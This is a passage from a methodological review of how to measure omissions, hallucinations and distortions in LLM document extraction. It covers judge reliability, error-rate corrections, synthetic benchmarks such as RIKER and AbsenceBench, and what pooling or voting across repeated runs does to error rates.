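Those figures mean that GPT-4 flagged about 47% of the complete summaries. If only 5% of summaries had omissions, it would flag about half of all summaries, and nine in ten flags would be false. Some of the flags on complete summaries may be fair, since every summary leaves something out. The surgeons also found critical omissions in 2% of the summaries they had labelled complete.

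A much simpler program did better, with a recall of 88% and a precision of 93%. It looks for words in the report whose embeddings are far from those of the words in the summary. If a report describes a hepatectomy (removal of part of the liver) without infection and the summary mentions only "surgery", the words "hepatectomy" and "infection" get high omission scores. However, half the sentences were missing in this test, so it doesn't show whether the program would detect one missing requirement.

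The most encouraging result comes from a task closer to comparing two lists. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split reviews of scientific papers into single criticisms and used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two criticisms raised the same issue. On 164 pairs, it recognised 87.1% of the true matches (sensitivity) and rejected 96.8% of the pairs that didn't match (specificity).

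Even a specificity of 96.8% can be too low for a long list. If the judge compares a missing requirement with 50 items in the output and has a 3.2% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance of at least one false match is 80%. The real chance should be much lower, because most pairs in a specification are plainly different. But each comparison could still hide an omission, so researchers should test the judge on whole lists as well as single pairs.

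Agreement between models can't replace testing them against human judgments. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models label medical advice, for example by whether it told the patient to see a doctor. The models' average Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.118. Two of the models gave the same label for referrals to tests or specialists in 97.6% of cases, yet their kappa was 0.000 because nearly every answer was "no".

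Liu and colleagues found that the choice of judge could reverse a finding. One model judged that patients who wrote with few details were told to seek care more often than those who wrote carefully, and another judged the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not tell which judge was right. They recommend using several judges and publishing how well the judges agree.

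### Model cards judged by a jury of models

Toma and colleagues used a jury of models to check the cards written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each section with the files it cited, and GPT-5 decided when they disagreed. The jury found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). It found one to three incorrect sections in each of the other 22, about 31 in total, or 2% of all sections.

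Nobody systematically checked these verdicts, which could have missed real errors or flagged false ones. Gemini was judging its own work, and if it overlooked an error, both of the other models had to catch it. Some of the jury's complaints were about files that the researchers had removed or shortened before the jury saw them. Others arose because the sources disagreed. For the language model BLOOM, a configuration file gives a vocabulary of 250,880 entries and the paper gives 250,680. The card used the first number but cited both sources.

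The researchers did check a different jury, which looked for text in the wrong section of the reorganised cards. They confirmed 28 of its 38 flags (74%). They did not check the sections it passed, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the error count. The 48 generated cards have about 1,630 sections. If the jury wrongly flagged just 1% of the correct sections, about 16 of the 31 errors it reported would be false alarms, so the finding that 26 cards were fully correct is only a rough estimate.

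### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Researchers who know how often a judge errs can correct the rate it reports. For hallucinations, sensitivity is the share of hallucinated items that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported items that it leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from the two sources of flags:

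- observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

- true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of a model's items, the corrected hallucination rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 1,500 items, 100 are hallucinated and 1,400 are supported. The judge flags 80 of the hallucinated items and 70 of the supported ones, so nearly half of its 150 flags are false.

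The same judge can also report a rate that is too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that whether a judge overstates or understates the rate depends on how common the errors are. This judge overstates true rates below 20%, because false alarms outnumber misses, and understates those above 20%. It also reduces the measured difference between two models by a quarter.

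In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from items that people have labelled by hand, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate. Here *o* is the observed rate, *t* the corrected rate, *se* the sensitivity and *sp* the specificity. The judge scores *n* items, and people label *m₁* hallucinated and *m₀* supported items to test it:

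- variance ≈ [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] ÷ (se + sp − 1)²

The 95% confidence interval is roughly the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, with small adjustments for small samples. In the example, labeling 100 supported and 100 hallucinated items gives an interval of 0% to about 12%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labeling more supported items narrows the interval. With 164 supported and 36 hallucinated items, the split given by the researchers' rule, the interval is about 1% to 11%.

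The judge may not be worth using here. If people checked 200 randomly chosen items and found 13 hallucinations, they would get a narrower interval, about 4% to 11%. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both, or about 95% when the true rate is near 7%, before it can beat the same number of direct human checks. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies met the formula's condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test.

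### When the correction fails

The formula can give impossible results. If the judge in the example flagged only 4% of items, the corrected rate would be −1.3%, because false flags alone should reach about 5% at a specificity of 0.95. The usual remedy is to report zero, but a negative rate may also mean that the specificity estimate is wrong for these documents.

Scores from a judge that flags nothing cannot be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food orders. The chatbot's automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the correction formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

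In 220 conversations, the model judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. Its form had no category for such faults, so it scored 113 of them under "brand voice", and the quality check did not use those scores. A judge of extracted items likewise needs a category for every kind of error the researchers want to count, including distortions.

A weak judge makes the correction unstable, because sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to zero and dividing by it magnifies errors. Comparisons between models can also be wrong if researchers measure the judge's error rates on one model's output and apply them to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrated both problems using two small models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.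 For the judge, Mistral Large, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

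The shared correction made the error much larger, and its interval still excluded the true value. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the rate in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's scores on all items and on that sample. It is more stable because it gives a poor judge little weight. Here it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead.

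Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ and similar methods can be biased if errors are more common in the labelled sample than in the items being scored. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. The safest design is to label a random sample of each model's output on the documents in question, which also shows whether the judge's error rates differ between models. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and drawing a weaker conclusion if either measure is low or differs between models.

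Both methods assume the human labels are correct. If the people who label the sample miss a fifth of the hallucinations, the corrected rate will be about a fifth too low, no matter how many items the judge scores.

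## Experiments in which the truth is known by construction

Researchers can avoid depending on human labels by choosing the facts first and then generating documents that state them. The list of facts serves as the reference set, so no item can be missing because an expert overlooked a footnote. Researchers also know what the documents do not contain. For example, someone who generated the pump specification this way would know for certain that it required no certificate for explosive atmospheres.

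### Facts first, documents second

The largest experiments of this kind use RIKER, a test that Roig (2026) introduced in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts, then inserts them into templates for leases, sales agents' reports and staff evaluations. The templates vary in tone, order and standard wording. The same people recur across the documents, so the agent who closed a lease may also have written a sales report and received an evaluation. No language model writes any of the text, so no model can benefit from documents that resemble its own writing.

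The program also generates the questions from the database. Some are about a fact in one document, such as the monthly rent. Others require several documents, such as the number of leases a landlord has. The rest are probes about things that don't exist. A probe may name a landlord who appears in none of the documents, using a name from the same pool as the real ones so that it looks plausible. Or it may be about a detail that a particular lease leaves out, such as the pet deposit when the lease has no clause about pets. The correct answer to a probe is "Unknown" or "N/A", and any specific answer is a hallucination. Because the database holds every answer, a program can score the responses without a judge.

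### Invented answers from 35 models

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, gave the test to 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The prompts held about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The longest came to roughly 150,000 English words. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token.

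The fabrication rate is the share of probes that a model answered with something invented. The table uses each model's best result at each length across all temperatures and hardware types.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Best model | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35 | 1.19% | GLM 4.5 | 7 |
| 128,000 | 26 | 3.19% | GLM 4.5 | 5 |
| 200,000 | 11 | 10.25% | Qwen3 Next 80B | 0 |

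The median model at 32,000 tokens fabricated on about 26% of probes. Model size was a poor predictor of the fabrication rate. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 40% with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion.

The lowest rate more than triples between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, mainly because GLM 4.5 can't take 200,000-token prompts. Qwen3 Next rose only from 7.0% at the shortest length to 8.0% and then 10.3%. Other models did much worse. GLM 4.6, for example, also started at 7.0% but fabricated on 70% of probes at 200,000 tokens.

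Longer prompts also held more documents, from 110 in the shortest to 637 in the longest in the January version of the test, so the model had to tell apart many more people with similar records. In a single long specification, length alone may cause fewer errors, or cross-references may cause more.

### How far to trust the lowest rates

The 1.19% rate is the best of several results. At a temperature of zero, GLM 4.5 fabricated on 1.59% of probes on Nvidia hardware and 1.88% on AMD hardware. The percentages imply 126 probes at this length, each asked eight times, so the difference between 1.19% and 1.88% is 7 answers out of 1,008. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results makes little difference here, but it can hide a serious problem. The best-case rates include DeepSeek V3.1's 6.35% on Nvidia hardware but omit its 14.38% on AMD hardware, which was probably higher because the AMD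 machines ran older software.

The number of different probes matters too. The January test had about 11 probes at 32,000 tokens, and Qwen3 Next fabricated on 40.9% of them over eight runs. In March, its rate was 7.0%. Roig had already suspected that the high rate came from having so few probes. Running the same 11 probes eight times gives 88 answers, but consistently failing one probe still raises a model's fabrication rate by about nine percentage points.

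Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, but none of the 35 models is Kamiwaza's own, so the conflict of interest seems mild. The templates are a greater limitation. Roig generated four sets of documents from the same templates and found that the overall accuracy of the best models varied by only 1.5 percentage points across the sets. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on particular names and dates, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for documents with merged table cells, revision notes and inconsistent units.

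Roig describes success on the test as necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents. It may not even be necessary, because a model could confuse hundreds of nearly identical leases in one prompt and still extract a single specification well.

### Finding facts and admitting their absence

A model that answered "Unknown" to everything would have a fabrication rate of zero, so a second measure is needed alongside that rate. Roig uses grounding, the share of questions about a single document that a model answers correctly. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air had almost the same grounding at 32,000 tokens, 90.2% and 91.5%. But Llama fabricated on 49.5% of probes and GLM on 3.4%, a difference that a test limited to facts in the documents would have missed.

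The published scores don't support Roig's conclusion that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are only weakly correlated. Across the 35 models, the correlation between grounding and fabrication at 32,000 tokens is about −0.7, so models that find more facts generally invent fewer answers. The exceptions are large enough that researchers still need to test both.

Omissions and distortions lower the grounding score equally, so subtracting it from one does not give the omission rate. Roig could use RIKER's database to separate the two, which would be more useful for extraction than a more precise fabrication rate. Some questions ask for a full list, such as all of a landlord's tenants, but their scores are reported only as part of an average that includes counting, adding and comparing questions.

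### Temperature

Many users set the temperature to zero to make a model more factual. The model then always chooses the most probable next token. Roig compared four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) in 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them (60%) and the lowest fabrication rate in 42 (47%).

Roig infers that higher temperatures reduce fabrication more often than not, and that setting the temperature to zero can therefore increase it. But this inference compares zero with the best of three other temperatures. Zero did best in 47% of cases, and it would have done so in only about a quarter if temperature made no difference, so the result favours zero. The differences were usually small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about two percentage points.

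The stronger argument against a temperature of zero is that some models repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. With 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 14.1% of responses at zero and 2.1% at a temperature of 1.0. With 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did so in 2.6% of responses at zero and 0.05% at 1.0. In an extraction task, this repetition could cut off the rest of the list and cause many omissions at once, so a researcher who uses zero should count unfinished responses separately.

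### Newer and proprietary models

*Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) repeated the test in June with 91 models and variants, including some of OpenAI's. At 200,000 tokens, 18 of 54 fabricated answers to fewer than 10% of probes, which no model had done in March. Qwen3.5-397B fabricated on 0.3% of probes and GPT-5.4 on 0.7%, both using reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering.

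The new results also strengthen the case for testing the two abilities separately. All the figures in the table are for 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Test | Correct on facts in one document | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | March | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | March | 90.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | June | 97.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | June | 98.4% | 15.9% |
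| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | June | 99.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no reasoning | June | 99.1% | 14.4% |

Reasoning usually helps, but not always. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 was slightly better at finding facts but invented answers ten times as often as with reasoning. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning was the best of all 91 at finding facts, but it fabricated answers on more than a quarter of probes, twice as many as without reasoning.

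The June test is not an independent replication, because Lewis's company, Signal65, worked on it with Kamiwaza and had supplied the computers for the March study. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) describes a separate test with a similar aim. Its 204 questions ask about a measure that the document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 passed 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 passed all of them, but it worked as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable. Even a perfect score on 204 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

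### From trap questions to false items

A fabrication rate of 25% does not mean that a quarter of an extracted list is false. The rate applies only when someone asks for something that isn't there. On a fixed form, the share of false values also depends on how many fields the document leaves blank. If *f* is the fabrication rate on blank fields, *b* the share of fields that are blank, and *a* the share of the other fields that the model fills, then:

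- invented share of the values given = f × b ÷ [f × b + a × (1 − b)]

Suppose a model fills in every reported field and invents a value for 25% of the blank ones. If 10% of a form's fields are blank, 2.7% of the values the model gives will be invented. In the sensor study, whose blank fields were natural probes, 79% of the fields were blank, so 48% of the values would be invented at the same fabrication rate. At GPT-5.4's fabrication rate of 1.6%, these shares would be 0.2% and 5.7%.

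These conversions are rough because a probe such as "What is the pet deposit in this lease?" presupposes that there is one, which puts more pressure on the model to name a deposit than a form that allows "N/A" does. The formula also leaves out distortions.

The formula doesn't apply to open lists, because no question names a particular absent requirement and any additions come from the model. A model that answers every trap question correctly could still add a non-return valve that the pump specification doesn't mention. To measure such additions, a researcher would have to generate specifications from a known list of requirements and ask the model for every requirement in each one.

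### Errors planted in a finished table

Researchers can also deliberately introduce errors into a real document. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues did this in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) to test whether a model can check a person's work. One reviewer had extracted data by hand from publications on health in urban planning, and the researchers planted 39 errors in the entries for ten of these publications. They changed publication dates and policy types, moved text into the wrong column, swapped entries between publications, and inserted random sentences. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded, the table and the publications, and told it to compare them carefully.

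Claude found 2 of the 39 errors (5%), even though it had suggested 53 changes when it reviewed the original table. A reviewer thought 12 of those changes might be useful. Someone who saw only the suggestions could easily have mistaken them for a thorough check.

The sample is small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The model also received five publications at a time, which probably made the task harder than checking one entry against one page. But planting errors is a good way to test a checker before relying on it. At a detection rate of 5%, a checker would miss every error in a table with 20 independent errors about a third of the time.

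Planted omissions would be even harder to detect. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a model reviewed lists whose complete correct contents were known. It objected to 94% of the lists with a wrongly added item, but also to 64% of those without one. It called for additions to 64% of the incomplete lists and 54% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model could detect false items to some extent, but its complaints about missing items were almost no help in identifying which lists were incomplete.

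### Whether models notice deleted text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest form of omission detection. Models received an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers deleted, and had to list everything missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The tasks required no knowledge of the subject, and a simple program could have solved all of them.

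Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best of 14 models at finding deletions, with an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code. For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of deleting original ones. Three models scored nearly 99.5% at finding the insertions in poems, but on deletions they scored 73.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 32.8% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 30.2% (GPT-4.1-mini).

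Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. The model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, Claude's average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. The improvement fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where.

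Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think consecutive deletions are easier to recover because the model can continue the original text. If the same pattern holds for extraction, a model judge would be least reliable on nearly complete lists, which most need a careful check.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, points out that markers can't help a judge of real extractions, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing. Checking for each expected item in turn works better, and a judge with a reference set already does this. The poor AbsenceBench scores therefore apply mainly to judges that have only the document.

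The scores are weak evidence about current models. In June 2026, AbsenceBench's official results page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed the original 14 models, with a top score of 71.2%. A third-party list, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, includes a May 2026 result in which the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as part of a system that produces code, scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 44.7% on code changes. A model that can run a line-by-line comparison doesn't need to notice the gaps itself, but such a comparison won't find a missing requirement if the extraction paraphrases the source.

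### A reference that only looked certain

Having a model copy a document word for word seems to offer a known truth without artificial text, because many PDFs contain an embedded text layer that a program can read directly. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* (2026) used the text layer of a 317-page Canadian public inquiry report as its reference. Gemini Flash 3.5 transcribed the pages from their images, and a program compared about 70,000 words of matching paragraphs.

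The two versions differed in 3.34% of words, but the researchers checked the printed pages and found that most of the differences were not the model's errors. The text layer had kept about 478 hyphens from the ends of lines and had the wrong capitalisation in about 175 places, such as "COvID" for "COVID". These cases explain only some of the roughly 2,300 differences that 3.34% implies, and the study doesn't itemise the rest. The hand check of the remaining candidates found four genuine changes by Gemini, or about one in 17,500 words.

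Three of the four changes corrected apparent mistakes in the source, such as replacing the misprint "theme" with "them". The fourth changed the surname Mae to Mac. All four count as distortions in an extraction task, even when they improve the text. After the researchers told Gemini to copy every character and correct nothing, it made zero to two such changes in each of five runs, and none of the changes altered a fact.

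Some of the other tools made more dangerous changes. Mistral OCR turned the place name Portapique into "Portuguese" in all five runs. Marker changed "denturist", a person who makes dentures, to "dentist" in all seven runs. In one run, a system that uses Claude to edit its text changed Highway 4 to Highway 2. A reader would have no reason to suspect any of these changes, and a wrong pressure in a specification would be just as hard to notice.

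The low error rate applies to running text. The comparison left out tables, where specifications often put their values, and paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters, which would exclude many single requirements. It also covered only paragraphs that had a counterpart in the other version, so the error count would not have included any whole paragraph that Gemini skipped.

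## What repeated queries reveal

Repeating a query shows which errors are stable and which appear only in some runs. In the transcription test, "Portuguese" replaced "Portapique" in every run, while the change to Highway 2 appeared only once. Merging the runs can recover items that one run missed. Repeating a query also produces several error rates, which are easy to confuse.

### Four rates from the same runs

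Suppose we ask a model three times to extract the 12 requirements of the pump specification. It finds 5 of them in all three runs, 4 in two runs, 1 in a single run, and 2 in none. It also invents the certificate for explosive atmospheres in one run and a non-return valve in two.

| Output scored | Requirements found | Omission rate | False items | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single run | 8 of 12 | 33% | 1 of 9 | 11% |
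| Pooled output of three runs | 10 of 12 | 17% | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| Majority vote (items in at least two runs) | 9 of 12 | 25% | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The average over single runs estimates the omission and hallucination rates to expect from one query. The pooled rates apply only to someone who merges the lists from all runs, and the voted rates only to someone who drops items that only a minority of runs returned. Quoting the pooled omission rate (17%) alongside the voted hallucination rate (10%) would be misleading because they describe different lists.

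The fourth quantity is the chance that a particular hallucination appears at least once. If the model invents the certificate with probability *h* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance over *K* runs is:

- chance of at least one appearance = 1 − (1 − h)^K

When *h* is 10%, this probability is 27% for three runs and 65% for ten. Pooling many runs therefore collects rare hallucinations as well as correct items that the model rarely finds.

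### Components from 100 patents

Chen and Fleming tested pooling on an open list in February 2026. They asked four models, all since superseded, to list the components of systems described in 100 patents. Each of their four prompts asked for the complete list but took a different approach, such as looking for named parts or tracing how signals travel through the system. They drew one to four prompts at random, merged the resulting lists and compared them with a reference set. The third column below shows what recall would have been if every component were equally hard to find and the prompts missed components independently.

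| Prompts pooled | Recall | Recall if independent and equally hard | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 88.2% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 95.9% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 98.6% | 16.9% |

The omission rate fell from 34% to 8%, mostly after the second prompt, while the unmatched share of the output rose from 43% to 83%.

That 83% is not a hallucination rate, because many of the unmatched items were probably aliases of components already on the list. Chen and Fleming consider aliases the main cause of low precision, but one of their prompts asked the model to deduce components from the system's functions, which may also have led it to add parts that the patents never mention. Merging the lists evidently removed few duplicates. The averages imply that for every 10 components in the reference set, one prompt returned about 11 items and four prompts about 54, so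 each extra prompt added roughly 14 items, more than a single prompt's whole list.

The researchers cleaned up the pooled lists by asking the model up to four questions about each candidate, such as whether it was a real sensor or another name for one already listed. They kept a candidate if at least half the answers supported it. The table lists recall first, then precision.

| Model | One prompt | Four prompts pooled | Pooled, then validated four times |
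|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.3%, 51.7% | 91.9%, 16.5% | 81.9%, 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0%, 73.9% | 91.9%, 14.8% | 80.2%, 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.3%, 55.1% | 92.4%, 19.9% | 75.4%, 72.5% |
| Qwen VL-Max | 60.7%, 48.2% | 92.0%, 16.4% | 88.0%, 77.4% |
| Average | 65.6%, 57.3% | 92.1%, 16.9% | 81.4%, 73.8% |

Chen and Fleming give 92% recall and 73.8% precision as the limits of their method, but no output reached both. When precision was 73.8%, recall was 81.4%, because validation removed about one in nine of the true components that pooling had found. The complete procedure still beat a single prompt by about 16 points on both measures, except with Gemini, where precision fell slightly.

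One row of their results is misleading. They state that they fixed extraction at four prompts while varying the number of validation questions, but the row for no validation repeats the single-prompt figures (65.6% recall and 57.3% precision). The row should show 92.1% recall and 16.9% precision. Adding one validation question therefore cuts recall to 73.6% and raises precision to 66.7%, although the printed row makes it seem to improve both.

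Chen and Fleming call their reference set the ground truth but don't say who compiled it or how. This matters because the four models started almost 10 points apart in recall and ended within half a point of one another, which would be unlikely unless something outside the models set the limit. Some of the last 8% may be components that the patents don't clearly mention or that the scoring failed to match, and more queries would not recover those.

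### Why pooling stops helping

Let *p* be the chance that one run finds a particular item. If runs are independent, all *K* of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^K. Chen and Fleming use this formula to argue that omissions fall exponentially, and in their illustration, four attempts with a 60% chance each find 97.4% of the items. The argument is valid for one item, but *p* differs between items, so the omission rate of a whole list is an average:

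- expected omission rate of the pooled output = mean of (1 − p)^K over all items

Suppose a specification has 70 easy requirements, each with a 90% chance of being found, and 30 hard ones with a 10% chance. One run finds 66 on average. If all 100 had a 66% chance, four runs would miss 1.3 of them. In fact they miss almost 20, nearly all of them hard:

- 70 × 0.1⁴ + 30 × 0.9⁴ = 0.007 + 19.7 = 19.7

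The first two runs find nearly all the easy requirements, and after that each run has only a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. For two runs, there is an exact expression for the extra omissions:

- mean of (1 − p)² = (1 − mean p)² + variance of p

For a given average *p*, the probability that a single run includes an item, two runs together miss more items when the items vary more in difficulty. The same is true for any larger number of runs K, because the probability that all K runs miss an item, (1 − *p*)^K, is a convex function of *p*. Additional runs never recover items with *p* = 0.

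Researchers can estimate *p*, the probability that a single run reports a given item, by repeating the extraction. In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025), a model processed one interview transcript ten times at various temperatures, and a limitation mentioned in the interview appeared in seven of the ten outputs. If *p* is 0.7, a single run would miss that limitation 30% of the time, while three independent runs would all miss it about 3% of the time.

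Varying difficulty can't fully explain the patent results, however. The first prompt found 65.6% of the components, and the next three added 22.3, 2.8 and 1.4 points. If the prompts were interchangeable, the ratio of each gain to the previous one would never fall, because the items still missing are increasingly the hard ones. The second gain was 34% of the first, so the third should have been at least 34% of 22.3, or 7.6 points, but it was 2.8.

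One very weak prompt among the four would produce this pattern. A single random draw would pick the weak prompt a quarter of the time, while any two prompts would include at least one good one. Chen and Fleming average over the prompts, so their tables don't show whether this happened. If it is the reason, much of the benefit of a second query was protection against a bad prompt, and testing the prompts beforehand would have achieved the same with fewer queries.

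Repeating an identical prompt helps much less. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had people and models decide from titles and abstracts which of 1,131 records belonged in a review on the social meaning of gaze. This is selection rather than extraction, but overlooking a relevant record is like omitting an item. The researchers confirmed 316 records as eligible after reading the full texts. They ran GPT-5.4, since superseded, twice with the same procedure.

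| Pair | Found by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5.4 runs | 261 and 262 | 40 | 9 | 87.3% |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 262 and 261 | 9 | 9 | 97.2% |
| Lead reviewer and a team of four assistants | 262 and 260 | 6 | 10 | 98.1% |

The two GPT-5.4 runs, the reviewer and the team each found almost the same number of records, but the second run recovered only 15 of the 55 records that the first had missed, while the reviewer recovered 46. Recall alone would not show this difference. Capture-recapture would have been similarly misleading, giving an estimate of 277 eligible records from the two model runs. The 98.1% is probably too high, because the researchers confirmed eligibility only for records that at least one of four screening procedures had let through. Even so, adding a different kind of reader was clearly more useful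 for finding missed records than running the model again.

### What a majority vote discards

Voting across runs removes hallucinations that appear in only a few runs, but it also removes true items that are hard to find. The table shows what happens to an item over five independent runs.

| Chance of appearing in one run | In the pooled output | In at least three of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | 99% |
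| 70% | 99.8% | 84% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 10% | 41% | 1% |

These percentages are the same for a true item and a hallucination. Voting works well if true items usually appear in more than half the runs and false ones in fewer. This is often true of a fixed form, where the model must answer every field. On an open list, a vote can delete true requirements that only a few runs found, which are the reason for running the model several times.

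In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tested voting on values from 18 papers about how calcium binds to a heart protein. Seven models each extracted the values from every paper five times. The researchers count a field as correct after the vote if at least three of the five runs got it right. The table shows five of the models.

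| Model | Worst and best run | Average run | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% to 96.7% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% to 93.8% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.4% to 92.7% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.5% to 93.0% | 85.6% | 87.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.4% to 95.2% | 82.5% | 89.0% |

Voting helped six of the seven models, especially those whose scores varied most between runs. Kimi scored 95.2% in one run and about 80% or less in the other four, so a single-run test could have ranked it near the top or at the bottom. Romanov and colleagues also publish each model's best run, but picking that run requires already knowing the answers. They corrected several mistakes in the reference set after nearly all the models' answers differed from it, and these corrections can only raise the models' scores.

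For open lists, simply merging the runs is hard to improve on. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) compared a plain union of repeated extractions with a list that a language model combined from them. The union reached the highest recall observed, while the model tended to drop true items that only one run had found.

Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction*, show how results change with the number of runs that must agree before an item is kept. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 180 times on each text about crops such as millet and buckwheat, using three prompts and varying the worked examples between runs. Their score, which combines F1, precision and recall, rose as they required more runs to agree, peaked at 100 of the 180, and then fell. This score gives precision as much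 weight as recall, so a lower threshold would suit someone who needs every item.

Most of the 180 runs were unnecessary. With a majority vote, the score rose from 0.481 with one run per prompt to 0.520 with 15, then stayed between 0.519 and 0.523 up to 60 runs per prompt. The extra runs mainly made the result more stable.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't remove the variation between runs, and many current models don't offer the setting. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) asked seven commercial models, each through two providers, whether public documents for blood glucose meters met a requirement. Each of the 14 resulting services received 70 prompts five times a day on two days. Eight services rejected a temperature of zero, and four accepted the setting but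 ignored it.

Twelve of the 14 services changed their verdict on at least one prompt. Within a single day, services changed their verdicts on between 0 and 18 of the 70 prompts. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, "Not satisfied" in another and "Cannot determine" in the other three. The quoted evidence changed more often than the verdicts. Through Anthropic's own service, the same model changed its verdict on 11 prompts and cited different passages on 23.

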